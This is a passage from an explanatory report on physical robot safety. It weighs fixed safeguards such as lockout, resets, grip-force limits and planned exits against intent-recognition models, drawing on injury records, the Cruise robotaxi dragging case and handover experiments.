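The protective stop worked as designed, but it ended as soon as the obstruction disappeared. The manufacturer's instructions called for an emergency stop before anyone cleared an obstacle, and investigators believe the man had not set one. The robot might have stayed still if it had recognised that he was working on its forks, or if a rule had prevented it from restarting until somebody pressed a reset button at a safe distance from them. The reset button is cheaper and easier to test than a recognition model, and it works even if the man is doing something that nobody trained the model to recognise.

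In other cases, the safeguards themselves may have failed. Wanda Holbrook died in 2015 while inspecting malfunctioning machinery at a Michigan factory. Courthouse News reported that her husband's lawsuit alleged a robot from a neighbouring section had entered hers and crushed her head. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* reports that the suit claimed the robot should not have been able to reach her and that various safety systems had failed.

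### Lockout and its limits

Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy and padlocking the switch in the off position. Each person who goes inside fits their own lock and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the machine until everyone is out. Layne recommends complete power shutdown and lockout for non-routine work on traditional industrial robots, as well as respecting the fenced area. Lockout is a pure example of a fixed rule because it does not depend on a sensor detecting anyone or a colleague remembering who is inside.

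In September 2026, a worker at a food factory in South Korea died four days after a robotic palletising machine crushed his upper body (설, 2026, *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*). Staff had stopped the machine because of a fault, dealt with the problem and told workers to leave the area. They then restarted it without noticing that he was still inside, arranging products on a pallet. The police are still investigating, but his colleagues could not have restarted the machine if he had put his own padlock on the power switch.

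An interlock normally allows a machine to run when its door is closed, on the assumption that everybody is outside, so it offers less protection to a person who is already inside. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry drawn from OSHA's files, describes a worker who went into a machine in 2019 to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door behind him. The arm hit him and ruptured his intestines.

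Lockout does not suit every job, because some faults only appear when the robot is moving. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old who entered a cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. He watched three robots complete two cycles. During the next cycle he stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on his head. For work on a live robot, engineers have to rely on measures such as low speed and the three-position enabling switch.

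People also skip lockout, or climb past a guard, because doing the job properly takes longer. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes the death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, in 1981. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada jumped over it. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off, although they only had to open the fence. Employers sometimes tolerate this sort of thing. After a supervisor died in running machinery at a GE Appliances factory in 2024, OSHA found that the company had let workers bypass the machines' safety doors, as Manufacturing Dive reported. (The report does not identify the machine as a robot.)

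People breaking the rules account for only a minority of robot injuries. CDC cites two early surveys of non-fatal injuries, in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of cases in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. In both countries, the largest share happened during programming or repair, when people often have a good reason to be close to the robot.

A critic of fixed rules could fairly reply that the designers of these systems failed to consider what workers wanted, such as a clean floor or a part from a shelf. But the designer, rather than the robot, needed to understand those purposes. A chute that carries scrap out of the cell removes the reason for going in, and workers are less likely to climb a fence if opening the gate is quicker.

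### Severe injuries

Deaths are too rare to show much about ordinary accidents. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the reports that US employers must send to OSHA after the most serious injuries, such as amputations.

Robots fixed in place caused 54 of these accidents. Most of the 66 resulting injuries were amputated fingers or broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and for collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities. A system that tracks only a worker's torso may miss the hand she has just put into a fixture. The robot then lacks information about her position and motion, which engineers could provide without having it estimate her intentions.

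The study covers only severe injuries. Sanders and colleagues found the written accounts too sparse and asked for more structured and detailed ones. The study also cannot provide an injury rate, since nobody knows how many hours people spent near robots during those years.

### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

The largest collection of robot injuries is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the state's compensation bureau, which insures about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and kept the 1,076 in which they agreed that a robot was definitely or probably involved.

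In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. The other 15%, known as lost-time claims, accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs.

Over the 20 years, claims fell by 51% and lost-time claims fell by 61%. In manufacturing, claims dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. This decline is the most encouraging evidence in the records for fixed safeguards because it coincided with new safety standards for industrial robots. However, Suresh and colleagues write only that the decline is "perhaps" evidence that the standards for collaborative applications worked.

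The study's cautious interpretation is justified because it has no comparison group, such as factories that ignored the standards. The overall US rate of recordable injuries also fell, from 8.9 per 100 workers in 1992 to 2.7 in 2021, according to the NSC. If that decline was steady, it comes to about 54% over any 19 years, close to the 51% fall in Ohio's robot claims. Many factories also shut for a time in 2020 because of Covid, so comparing 2001 with 2020 may exaggerate the trend in manufacturing.

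On the other hand, robots became much more common over these two decades, so the risk per robot might have fallen even more steeply than the number of injuries. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for some employers. Even a rate per employee would have been an imperfect measure, since many employees never go near a robot.

Injury counts alone don't show how dangerous each hour near a robot is. A factory might have 10 robot injuries one year and 5 the next. The risk per hour would be unchanged if workers spent half as many hours near robots in the second year, but would have fallen by three-quarters if they spent twice as many.

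Sources occasionally report accident rates per robot. Sanderson and colleagues quote a Swedish figure of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) gives the current number of robots, which would cause 125,000 accidents a year at the 1977 Swedish rate. The real number may be far lower, but the American studies do not show whether it is.

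The claims data are also incomplete. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves and so do not appear, and some workers never file a claim.

### Injuries that no stop could prevent

Many of the Ohio claims don't involve a robot hitting anyone. Overexertion and similar strains, such as back injuries from lifting robot components and muscle strains from loading parts, make up 20.6% of the total. Falls, slips and trips account for another 10.6%, and for almost 30% of the costs. Neither a protective stop nor an intent model could have prevented many of these injuries.

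Contact with objects and equipment accounts for 57.9% of claims, but that category also includes people who walked into something. Suresh and colleagues report separately on the kind of robot and its condition at the time:

| Feature | Share of claims | Alternative | Share of claims | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed base | 87.1% | Mobile | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Collaborative | 75.7% | Autonomous or automatic | 3.2% | 21.1% |
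| Caged | 13.9% | Uncaged | 31.2% | 54.8% |
| Powered | 48.5% | Unpowered | 18.8% | 32.7% |

In nearly one claim in five, the robot had no power, so its safety system could not have prevented the injury by stopping it. Someone might have bumped their head on an arm, for example, or a gripper might have fallen on someone's foot during a repair.

The table doesn't establish that cages prevent injuries. Uncaged robots appear in it more than twice as often as caged ones, but more than half of the descriptions don't mention whether there was a cage, and nobody knows how many of Ohio's robots had one. If two-thirds of them had no cage, the figures would suggest that cages made little difference.

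The decline in claims is therefore only indirect evidence for fixed safeguards. Better lifting equipment or drier floors would also have reduced the total, and Suresh and colleagues do not report a separate trend for people struck by moving robots.

### Handoffs and newer robots

The category of "collaborative" robots, which accounts for 75.7% of the injuries, includes much more than robots that work hand in hand with people. The reviewers used the label for applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and they applied it to claims going back to 2001, years before light collaborative arms were common in factories. A worker who loaded parts for a large welding robot could fall into the same category as one who took a tool from a robot's gripper.

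There is no standard code for a robot injury either, as Schoonover and colleagues point out, let alone for a handoff. If the robot at the packing bench cut a worker's palm, the Ohio data would probably list an open wound, the most common diagnosis in the study, caused by contact with an object. A researcher could tell that the robot had been handing her the knife only if someone had included that in the claim's description, which is one to three sentences long.

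Loading stations are the nearest thing to a handoff in these records. In The Machine Record's *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture*, a worker lost his left index finger in 2021 while loading and unloading a robotic welding station that had no light curtain. A curtain that kept the fixture from moving while his hand was in it would probably have saved the finger, without having to infer whether he was putting a part in or taking one out. But a loading station doesn't involve the hardest part of a handoff, when the person and the robot are both holding the object.

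The records also include only the occasions when protection failed or was missing. If a light curtain stops a robot ten thousand times without anyone getting hurt, no claim is filed. The records show that simple measures would often have prevented the deaths, but they can't be used to compare fixed safeguards with intent models, because traditional industrial robots, which Layne believes account for most of the deaths, don't have intent models.

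Humanoid robots have hardly any injury record. The Ohio data end in 2020 and those of Sanders and colleagues in 2022, before companies began using humanoids in any numbers. לוי (2026), in *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026 on experts' worries about humanoids in the workplace, including their weight, the risk that they fall over and the lack of clear standards. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. Cutting the power protects people well from an arm bolted to the floor, but it could make a robot that balances on two legs fall on someone.

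## When can a stop that works as programmed still cause harm?

A person can get hurt even when every component works as intended, because a stop ends a robot's motion without removing its weight, releasing its grip, or relieving any pressure on the person's body. This matters if the arm has already pinned someone's hand, if the gripper is holding an open knife, or if the robot needs its motors to stay standing.

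Engineers knew before they built humanoids that a stop can cause harm even when it works as programmed. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) gives the example of a cold mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension. If the power is cut suddenly, the sheet stays under tension and may break, so a controlled stop releases the tension first. In a fire, though, the advice is to cut the power immediately, so no single stop is right for every emergency at the mill.

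### Brakes that hold a person in place

Suppose the worker's hand is flat on the packing bench when the arm comes down on it. The robot detects the contact, stops and locks its brakes, which leaves the hand trapped under the arm. With the hand stiffness assumed in the earlier force example, 75 newtons per millimetre, a hand squeezed by 2 millimetres pushes back with 150 newtons. The force would drop somewhat as the flesh yields, but most of it would remain until somebody moved the arm.

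Robot manuals explain how to free people after an emergency stop. *Freeing a person caught by the robot*, part of a Yamaha manual, tells rescuers to shut off the robot's power with the emergency stop. They can then push the trapping axis away by hand, but if it has a brake, they must first release the brake through a menu on the controller. A vertical axis slides down as soon as its brake is released, so Yamaha tells rescuers to prop it up with a support stand beforehand. A rescuer who forgot the stand could drop the arm further onto the hand they were trying to free.

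All this takes time and usually a second person who knows the procedure. In the 1984 die-casting accident in Michigan, co-workers tried several times to move the robot off the operator before someone succeeded.

A designer can shorten the delay by putting a brake release within the worker's reach and balancing the arm so that it doesn't fall when she releases the brake. The designer can also program the robot to back away by itself after a contact. This works well for a hand caught under the gripper, since the arm came from above and can go back up. But if the worker's glove is caught in the gripper, backing away pulls her along. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could often distinguish these cases, because the force falls as the arm retreats from a pinned hand and rises if the arm is dragging something. The rule might then be to retreat a few millimetres and keep retreating only if the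 force is falling.

### What the gripper should do with the knife

Even when the brakes hold the arm still, the object can fall if the gripper opens. In Forge/OS, Ready Robotics' control software, an emergency stop or a protective stop locks the arm rigid, while any attached gripper releases its grip and turns off, according to the manual page *Safety modes*. Other grippers have a spring or a screw drive that keeps them closed without power.

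Opening the gripper when the arm stops is a sensible way to free a trapped finger, but a poor choice when the robot is holding a knife. In the Forge/OS system, the arm makes a protective stop when an obstacle triggers its force sensors. Suppose the worker's left elbow bumps the arm while her right hand is 30 centimetres below the blade. The arm stops, as it should, and the gripper opens. The knife reaches her hand a quarter of a second later at about 2.4 metres per second, leaving her hardly any time to notice it falling.

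| Situation at the moment of the stop | Gripper stays closed | Gripper opens |
|---|---|---|
| Knife just above an empty bench | Blade stays exposed in mid-air | Knife drops a short way onto the bench |
| Knife above her hand | She can take her hand away | Knife falls on her hand |
| Her hand firmly round the handle | She may pull harder, with the blade between them | She has the knife |
| Her finger caught in the gripper | Finger stays caught | Finger comes free, but the knife falls if nobody is holding it |

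Neither choice is best in every row. An integrator who knows the robot will carry knives would probably choose a gripper that stays closed, because a worker can usually walk away from a knife that isn't moving. She would then need another way to protect a caught finger, such as a hand-operated release or jaws too weak to do much damage.

The height of the knife matters too. Dropping it 2 centimetres onto the bench does no harm, but from 40 centimetres it may bounce off the edge and land on the worker's foot. If the motors still work, a better response is to lower the knife to the bench with the gripper closed and only then let go. This replaces an immediate stop with a short, planned movement, which is safe only if her hand isn't on the bench underneath.

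The robot can also avoid some stops. Forge/OS has a reduced mode in which the arm slows down but continues its task when a person comes within a set distance. Without a stop, nothing triggers the gripper to open, but the arm is still moving a knife near someone.

### Robots that need power to stand

When a humanoid loses power and falls, it can move faster than any designer would allow near a person.

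As a rough model, take a rigid, uniform pole of height L toppling from upright with its foot in place. When it has tilted by an angle θ, its top is moving at

v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.7 metres tall, the top is moving at 2.6 metres per second when it has tilted by 30 degrees, and at 7 metres per second when it reaches the floor. A real humanoid has knees and hips that fold, so it would fall differently, but the speeds give an idea of the problem. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). That limit reduces the harm from walking into somebody. It does nothing about the speed of a fall.

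The American company Agility Robotics ran into this problem early with its humanoid robot, Digit. *Built for the Real World*, published by the company, recounts that by its third generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot to protect people. If the controller lost contact with Digit, the robot fell, "creating new risks not previously accounted for".

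The next version of Digit had an onboard safety computer and could make a category 1 stop. During this stop, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, the joints keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Agility still decided this didn't protect people nearby well enough, so it kept the robots behind barriers.

Digit 5, the September 2026 model, is meant to work without barriers. It watches for people and steers clear of them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. The movement has a mechanical reason, since a robot that is already low has less far to fall. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on "exactly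 what sort of human presence is detected". Claims Journal reported that Digit 5 also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, but that humanoids with legs remain less predictable than similar machines on wheels and pose a bigger safety risk near people.

The detection system is not yet certified. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer that runs it, plans to work with Agility to check the software and AI components against functional-safety standards, including ISO 13849, before a third party does the final certification.

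Digit 5 handles the risk of falling on passers-by well, but it does not solve the handoff. Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean working in the same space as people *at a safe distance*. A robot that kneels whenever somebody comes close can't pass a knife to a person standing at a bench, so the designer needs an exception, just as with the 1.2-metre rule. During a handoff, the worker is also close enough for the robot to fall on her, and her feet may be where its knees would land.

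A controlled descent also depends on power, working joints and a working balance controller, any of which might have failed. Cutting the power to a fixed arm is attractive partly because it works when the motor controls don't, and a standing humanoid has no equivalent. Designers can add backup batteries or joints that sink slowly without power, but they then have to show that these work too.

The safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. According to the proposal for the standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards leave a gap: ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot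 that moves about, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial settings.

Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which would put publication around the middle of 2028. Novanta, a components maker that sits on the working group, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a planned European and German edition. The robots may arrive before the standard, since Koetsier expected humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by April 2028. ISO 25785-1 will also cover only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for installations, where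 questions about handing over knives would mostly belong, and neither part is meant for homes.

### Exits planned in advance

Programmers call an operation atomic if it either happens completely or doesn't happen at all. A bank transfer should be atomic, so that a computer crash cannot take money out of one account without putting it in the other. In the Automation World article *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that physical actions are not atomic, and that stopping one midway can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal wants engineers to define approved exits for when a robot loses its authorisation to continue.

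A supervisor may withdraw authorisation when there is no fault or hazard, for example by cancelling the knife delivery because she sent the wrong knife. The robot should still stop pursuing the task, but it has time to bring the action to a safe end. Some machines already have safe ways to end an action early. PackML and ISA-88, standards for organising the operation of packaging machines and batch processes, may define them, as may the positions that valves take when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that these methods cover every stage of the action.

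For the knife, an engineer might plan as follows:

- Before the arm lifts the knife out of the rack, it opens the gripper and withdraws.
- While the arm is carrying the knife, it stops, then lowers the knife onto a clear patch of bench away from the worker.
- Once her hand is on the handle, the arm stays still and the gripper opens only when she has a secure hold. If she lets go, the arm keeps the knife.
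- After the release, the arm withdraws along a path that avoids her.

None of these exits lets the robot complete the delivery on the grounds that the supervisor was wrong to cancel it. (Whether a robot should ever disregard a stop is a different question.) The exits also don't replace the emergency stop, since a worker who sees the blade moving toward her wrist needs the arm to halt at once.

Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. This is a good way to find stages that nobody thought about, but purely random timing would undertest the most difficult stage, the shared grip. If a handoff takes 6 seconds and the shared grip lasts half a second, only about 8 of every 100 interruptions would occur during it, so testers should add more there. They should also measure how long the withdrawal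 takes to reach the motors, which Gill-Lakhowal wants documented along with who approved each exit. If a cancellation arrives 0.3 seconds late, the robot may already be in the next stage, where a different exit applies.

### The Cruise collision

A planned exit can be worse than standing still if the machine chooses it because of a mistake. The best-documented example comes from a self-driving car.

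On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her at about 30 kilometres per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

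The car pulled over as a safety measure. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software made the car either stay put or pull over, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over often makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

Cruise (2024) published a technical investigation of the choice by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car rather than in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for a stop at the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane,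 but a map error made it treat its position as unacceptable, so it drove on.

The car worked as programmed in the sense that Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but its map was wrong and its program was inadequate.

Exponent concluded that the software's patchy classification of the woman did not contribute to the car's decision to move, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The car needed to locate her. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and did not track them.

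The car stopped dragging her because of a much cruder measurement, a difference in how far its wheels had turned. Her body resisted the car's motion and caused the mismatch, which put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. Even the final stop left a tyre on at least one of her legs, and rescuers had to free her, as they would a worker trapped under a locked robot arm.

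Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the term "minimal risk condition", which the industry uses for the state the car was trying to reach. The definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal. Koopman argues that once the car had lost track of a pedestrian it had probably just hit, it should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move.

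Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told the regulator that the car would have remained stationary with the update. Cruise estimated that the old software could have led to another dangerous crash of this kind about once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Its cars had covered only a little over 5 million miles, so road testing could easily have missed the problem. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025), by which time Cruise had gone out of business.

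The comparison with handoffs is limited because there is a strong reason to move a car out of a traffic lane, but seldom one to move a robot arm away from a bench. Still, the collision supports the case for fixed rules more than it may seem to. A simpler rule, to stay still after hitting anything, would have kept the pedestrian from being dragged, and so would a rule against moving until a person had checked.

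### What the robot has to detect

A defender of fixed rules can answer every failure in this section with another rule. The arm backs off if the force falls as it retreats. The gripper stays closed if a hand is below it. The humanoid kneels before the power goes off, and the car stays put if someone may be underneath. These rules specify which safe state to enter, and each depends on a condition that the machine has to detect.

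Most of the conditions that determine whether a stop causes harm are physical, such as whether someone is trapped and on which side, whether a hand is under the knife, who is carrying the knife's weight, and whether the robot has room to kneel. These don't depend on whether the worker wants to slit a carton or put the knife away, just as it didn't matter why the pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing the road. A robot that perfectly modeled the worker's plans would still drop the knife on her hand if it didn't know her hand was there.

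This is a strong reply to anyone who takes these accidents as proof that robots must understand intent. However, a single stop for every situation is easy to test largely because it needs hardly any information. Once the right response depends on a hand's position, the hand detector becomes part of the safety system and has to be reliable enough for that role.

When a dangerous situation is rare, even a fairly good detector for it can do more harm than a well-chosen default. As an invented example, suppose that in 10 of every 1,000 stops the worker has a finger caught in the gripper, and that in the other 990 the gripper is holding a knife above her hand. A gripper that always stays closed on a stop leaves 10 fingers caught. Suppose a detector that opens the gripper when it finds a caught finger catches 9 of those 10 cases, but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other stops. The robot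 then frees 9 fingers and drops the knife on her hand about 20 times. If a cut is at least as bad as a pinch, the detector has made things worse. It would do less harm than the default only if its false alarm rate were below about 0.9%.

Designers can make the robot rely less on detection by keeping the knife low over the bench, so that dropping it is less dangerous, or by putting a guard around the blade before the arm moves. They can also make the least harmful response the default and require strong evidence, or a person's confirmation, before the robot does anything else.

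Some choices depend on what the worker is about to do. A humanoid that has to lower itself to the floor would benefit from knowing which way she will step. If she pulls on the knife after the arm has stopped, she may be taking it or trying to free a glove caught in the gripper. Opening the gripper is right in the first case but drops the knife in the second. A sensor that measures only the pull cannot distinguish the two cases, but a camera that can see her fingers around the handle might.

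## Can fixed thresholds decide when to take or release an object?

In July 2022, a robot at the Moscow Chess Open closed its gripper on the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. According to Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, the robot was a six-axis tabletop arm with a two-finger gripper, programmed to play three people at once. The Washington Times (2022) describes a video in which the arm removes a chess piece, the boy quickly moves a piece onto the same square, and the gripper reaches for the new piece and catches his finger. Adults took about 15 seconds to free him. Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) reports that the robot broke the finger and that the boy finished the tournament in a cast, but ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022) disputes that the finger was broken.

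Chess officials blamed the boy for not waiting until the robot had finished. Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy’s Finger* quotes Sergei Smagin of the Russian Chess Federation, who called the robot "absolutely safe" and said, "There are certain safety rules and the child, apparently, violated them." Robophilosophy's *Chess Robot Breaks Finger of Young Opponent at the Moscow Open* objects that the robot should be the one following safety rules. This is the better view, because a child in a hurry will sometimes move early, and a risk assessment should have covered that. The Moscow Times (2022) quotes Smagin himself suggesting that the boy was probably short of time.

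This accident can support either side of the argument about intent. The boy seems to have been recapturing, one of the most predictable moves in chess. Chess programs choose their moves by working through the opponent's possible replies, so the software may well have already analyzed this one. It could predict his move, but the gripper apparently received no information about when his hand would arrive. A robot with even a simple model of turn-taking could have kept its gripper away from the square until his hand had left.

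A defender of fixed rules would argue for limiting the gripper's force. A 50-gram chess piece weighs half a newton, and padded jaws can hold it with a force of a few newtons. Jaws that can't squeeze harder than that won't break a finger, regardless of whose turn it is. The organisers could also have put a light curtain around the board. For chess, these measures are cheaper and easier to test than a model of the opponent.

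Fixed override rules are harder to apply to a handoff, where the person's hand is supposed to be on the object. The robot can't stop whenever it detects fingers, because it eventually has to take or release the object. Most robots decide when to do so by comparing a single measurement with a threshold.

### Letting go when the person pulls

Ortenzi and colleagues found in 2020 that in most of the work they reviewed, the robot let go completely as soon as it detected a pull, an approach they called simplistic. A sensor in the robot's wrist measures the force on the object, and the controller subtracts the object's weight. The gripper opens if the remaining force exceeds a limit, and an engineer can check the whole mechanism with a spring balance.

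The force limit is hard to choose. If it is high, the worker is pulling hard when the gripper lets go. Suppose her hand, forearm and the knife together behave like a mass of 1.7 kilograms, and she needs 0.15 seconds to react. The knife travels about 2 centimetres before she reacts if the gripper opens at 3 newtons, and about 13 centimetres if it opens at 20, which may be far enough to reach her other arm. This favours a low limit for a knife, but then a sleeve that catches on the handle can open the gripper.

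*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* measured how often fixed force thresholds fail. Twelve blindfolded people each took 10 objects from a robot arm with each of three release methods. When the robot was set to let go at a force of 1 newton in any direction, the person had a firm grip at release in only 67.5% of handovers. Several participants complained that the robot dropped objects as soon as they touched them.

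Another common method is to release the object once the person is carrying most of its weight. In the same experiment, the robot let go once the person had taken over 80% of the load, with a minimum of half a newton for light objects. This did no better, at 65%. The robot released a toothbrush too early after a slight upward nudge, and it never released some heavy objects because people held them without lifting and eventually gave up.

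Sighted people would probably have done better with both methods, since they can see an object slipping and adjust. The researchers used blindfolds to test the robot's decision on its own, and because some receivers, such as a mechanic lying under a car, can't see the object.

### People who do not pull

A pull threshold relies on people pulling the object. Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, tested this assumption with 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, the robot held an object out horizontally, asked the person to take it back, and let go at a pull of 3 newtons or after 10 seconds. The analysis covers eight of these handovers per person.

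Some people pulled the object out within 3 seconds of touching it. Others held it and hardly pulled while they tried to work out how the robot would release it, then pulled harder when nothing happened. A third group held on without pulling harder, and some asked the robot aloud to release the object. The release rule did not include speech, so they had to wait for the timer.

Of the 68 participants, 48 changed their behaviour from one handover to another. The change was large for 27 of them, who switched between pulling and merely holding. Another 17 switched between pulling promptly and pulling slowly, and 4 changed only whether they used one hand or two. The researchers conclude that a robot should adapt its release to the person and keep adapting during the interaction.

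This conclusion is reasonable for a robot that meets strangers, but less well supported for one at a packing bench. The participants knew only that the robot was interactive and autonomous. If someone had told them to pull gently, many might not have hesitated, and an employer can tell every worker to do that. The handovers also came after failures that the researchers had programmed into the robot, which may have made people more cautious than usual. The counts include changes in both directions, so they don't show whether people were gradually learning the rule.

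The same variability would cause problems for an intent model. A robot that learned from three handovers that a worker pulls promptly could be wrong about the fourth.

### What happens when the timer runs out

In the KTH study, the timed release was harmless because the gripper's large base supported the object after the jaws opened, so the person could lift it out.

An ordinary two-finger gripper holds an object only by squeezing it, so if it opens after 10 seconds, the object falls unless somebody has hold of it. The timer starts when the robot makes its request, not when the person first touches the object, so it doesn't indicate whether anybody is holding it. If a worker were still taping a carton after 10 seconds, the knife would fall onto the bench or the floor. If she reached for the handle at the last moment, the jaws might open before her fingers closed, and she might grab at the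 falling blade.

A safer rule would end the offer after 10 seconds without a pull, rather than release the knife. The robot could lower the knife onto a clear part of the bench, or keep holding it and ask again. Both responses are still fixed in advance and require no estimate of what she wants.

### How people let go

People hand objects to each other easily, and measurements of their grip suggest why a single force limit imitates them poorly. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications*, Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023) recorded 8,672 handovers between 13 pairs of people, using a baton containing force sensors. The transfer took about half a second from the receiver's first touch to the giver's final release.

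In one experiment, handing over a baton took longer when its weight was increased from 0.8 to 1.8 kilograms, and receivers pulled harder, though not in proportion to the weight. They also pulled harder when the giver's eyes were closed. A threshold that suits a light object that the giver can see may therefore be wrong for a heavy one or for a giver who can't see.

Measurements with the baton also showed that the receiver's grip becomes stronger than the giver's before the receiver is carrying most of the load. Khanna and colleagues infer that a robot can safely start to let go once the load has shifted, but that it will then release later than a human giver would. *Handover Control for Human-Robot and Robot-Robot Collaboration* notes that a human giver also keeps a slight grip on the object even when carrying almost none of its weight, in case the receiver doesn't have it. A gripper that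 opens fully at a threshold lacks this protection.

Sighted givers also time their release by watching the receiver. In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* (Controzzi, Singh and colleagues, 2018), 14 people held out a small block while a trained experimenter reached for it at one of three speeds. The givers began to loosen their grip at about the moment of contact, whatever the speed, and loosened it more quickly if the hand had come in fast. When blindfolded, they started later. Nerve signals are too slow for givers to adjust so smoothly only after feeling the contact, so they must have been predicting when the hand would arrive.

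In a second experiment, 11 people took the block from a robotic hand that varied how soon it began to release and how quickly it let go. They found quick releases more fluent and rarely thought the robot was too fast. But the block weighed 160 grams and had no sharp edges, so this is evidence about comfort. People might want a slower release from a robot holding a knife.

*A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* found only four studies that had recorded grip forces on the object. In all four, the giver's grip weakened at about the same rate as the receiver's strengthened.

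### Release based on more than one reading

Newer methods look for a pattern of forces instead of a single value. The robot in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* tests the person's grip before letting go. It moves the object up and down by at most 2 centimetres and measures the resistance. A hand closed around the object resists movement in both directions, while one that only touches it from below resists just the downward movement. The robot lets go when it is 99% confident that the person can support half the object's weight and push back with half a newton in either direction.

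With this method, the person had a firm grip in 117 of 120 handovers (97.5%). The robot determined whether the person had hold of the object and then applied a fixed criterion, without having to infer what the person wanted. Someone who favors fixed rules could therefore use the method without accepting that robots need to model intent.

With the probing method, a strong sideways push can register as a firm grip, and some participants found the robot slow. If the object were a knife, probing would move the blade up and down while the worker's fingers were closing near it, so the blade would need a guard. Participants also gave the 1-newton rule slightly better scores for workload and usability than the probing method, even though the rule failed in almost a third of handovers. Usability ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a robot lets go safely.

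*Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ferrari, Pupa and Secchi, 2024) describes a neural network trained to recognise when a person is really taking an object, using roughly the last second of force readings from the robot's wrist sensor. The training data included deliberate knocks, because people feeling for a tool behind them tend to bump it. In a test, 20 people facing away from the robot arm each asked for three tools. The network made 2 errors in 60 handovers, compared with 16 in 60 for a force threshold. An error was a dropped tool, a difficult release or a failure to release.

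In this comparison, the arm with the network also yielded when the person pushed or pulled it, while the arm with the threshold did not, so we can't attribute the better result to the network alone.

*Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (Marra, Berti and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. A humanoid held a box between its hands, and its control network received camera images and about 0.9 seconds of force readings from the fingertips. Ten people tested three versions of the robot in 100 trials each. They took the box in half the trials. In the other half, they first spent 30 seconds on misleading actions, such as tapping the box, pushing it the wrong way or tugging it briefly, while the robot was supposed to hold on.

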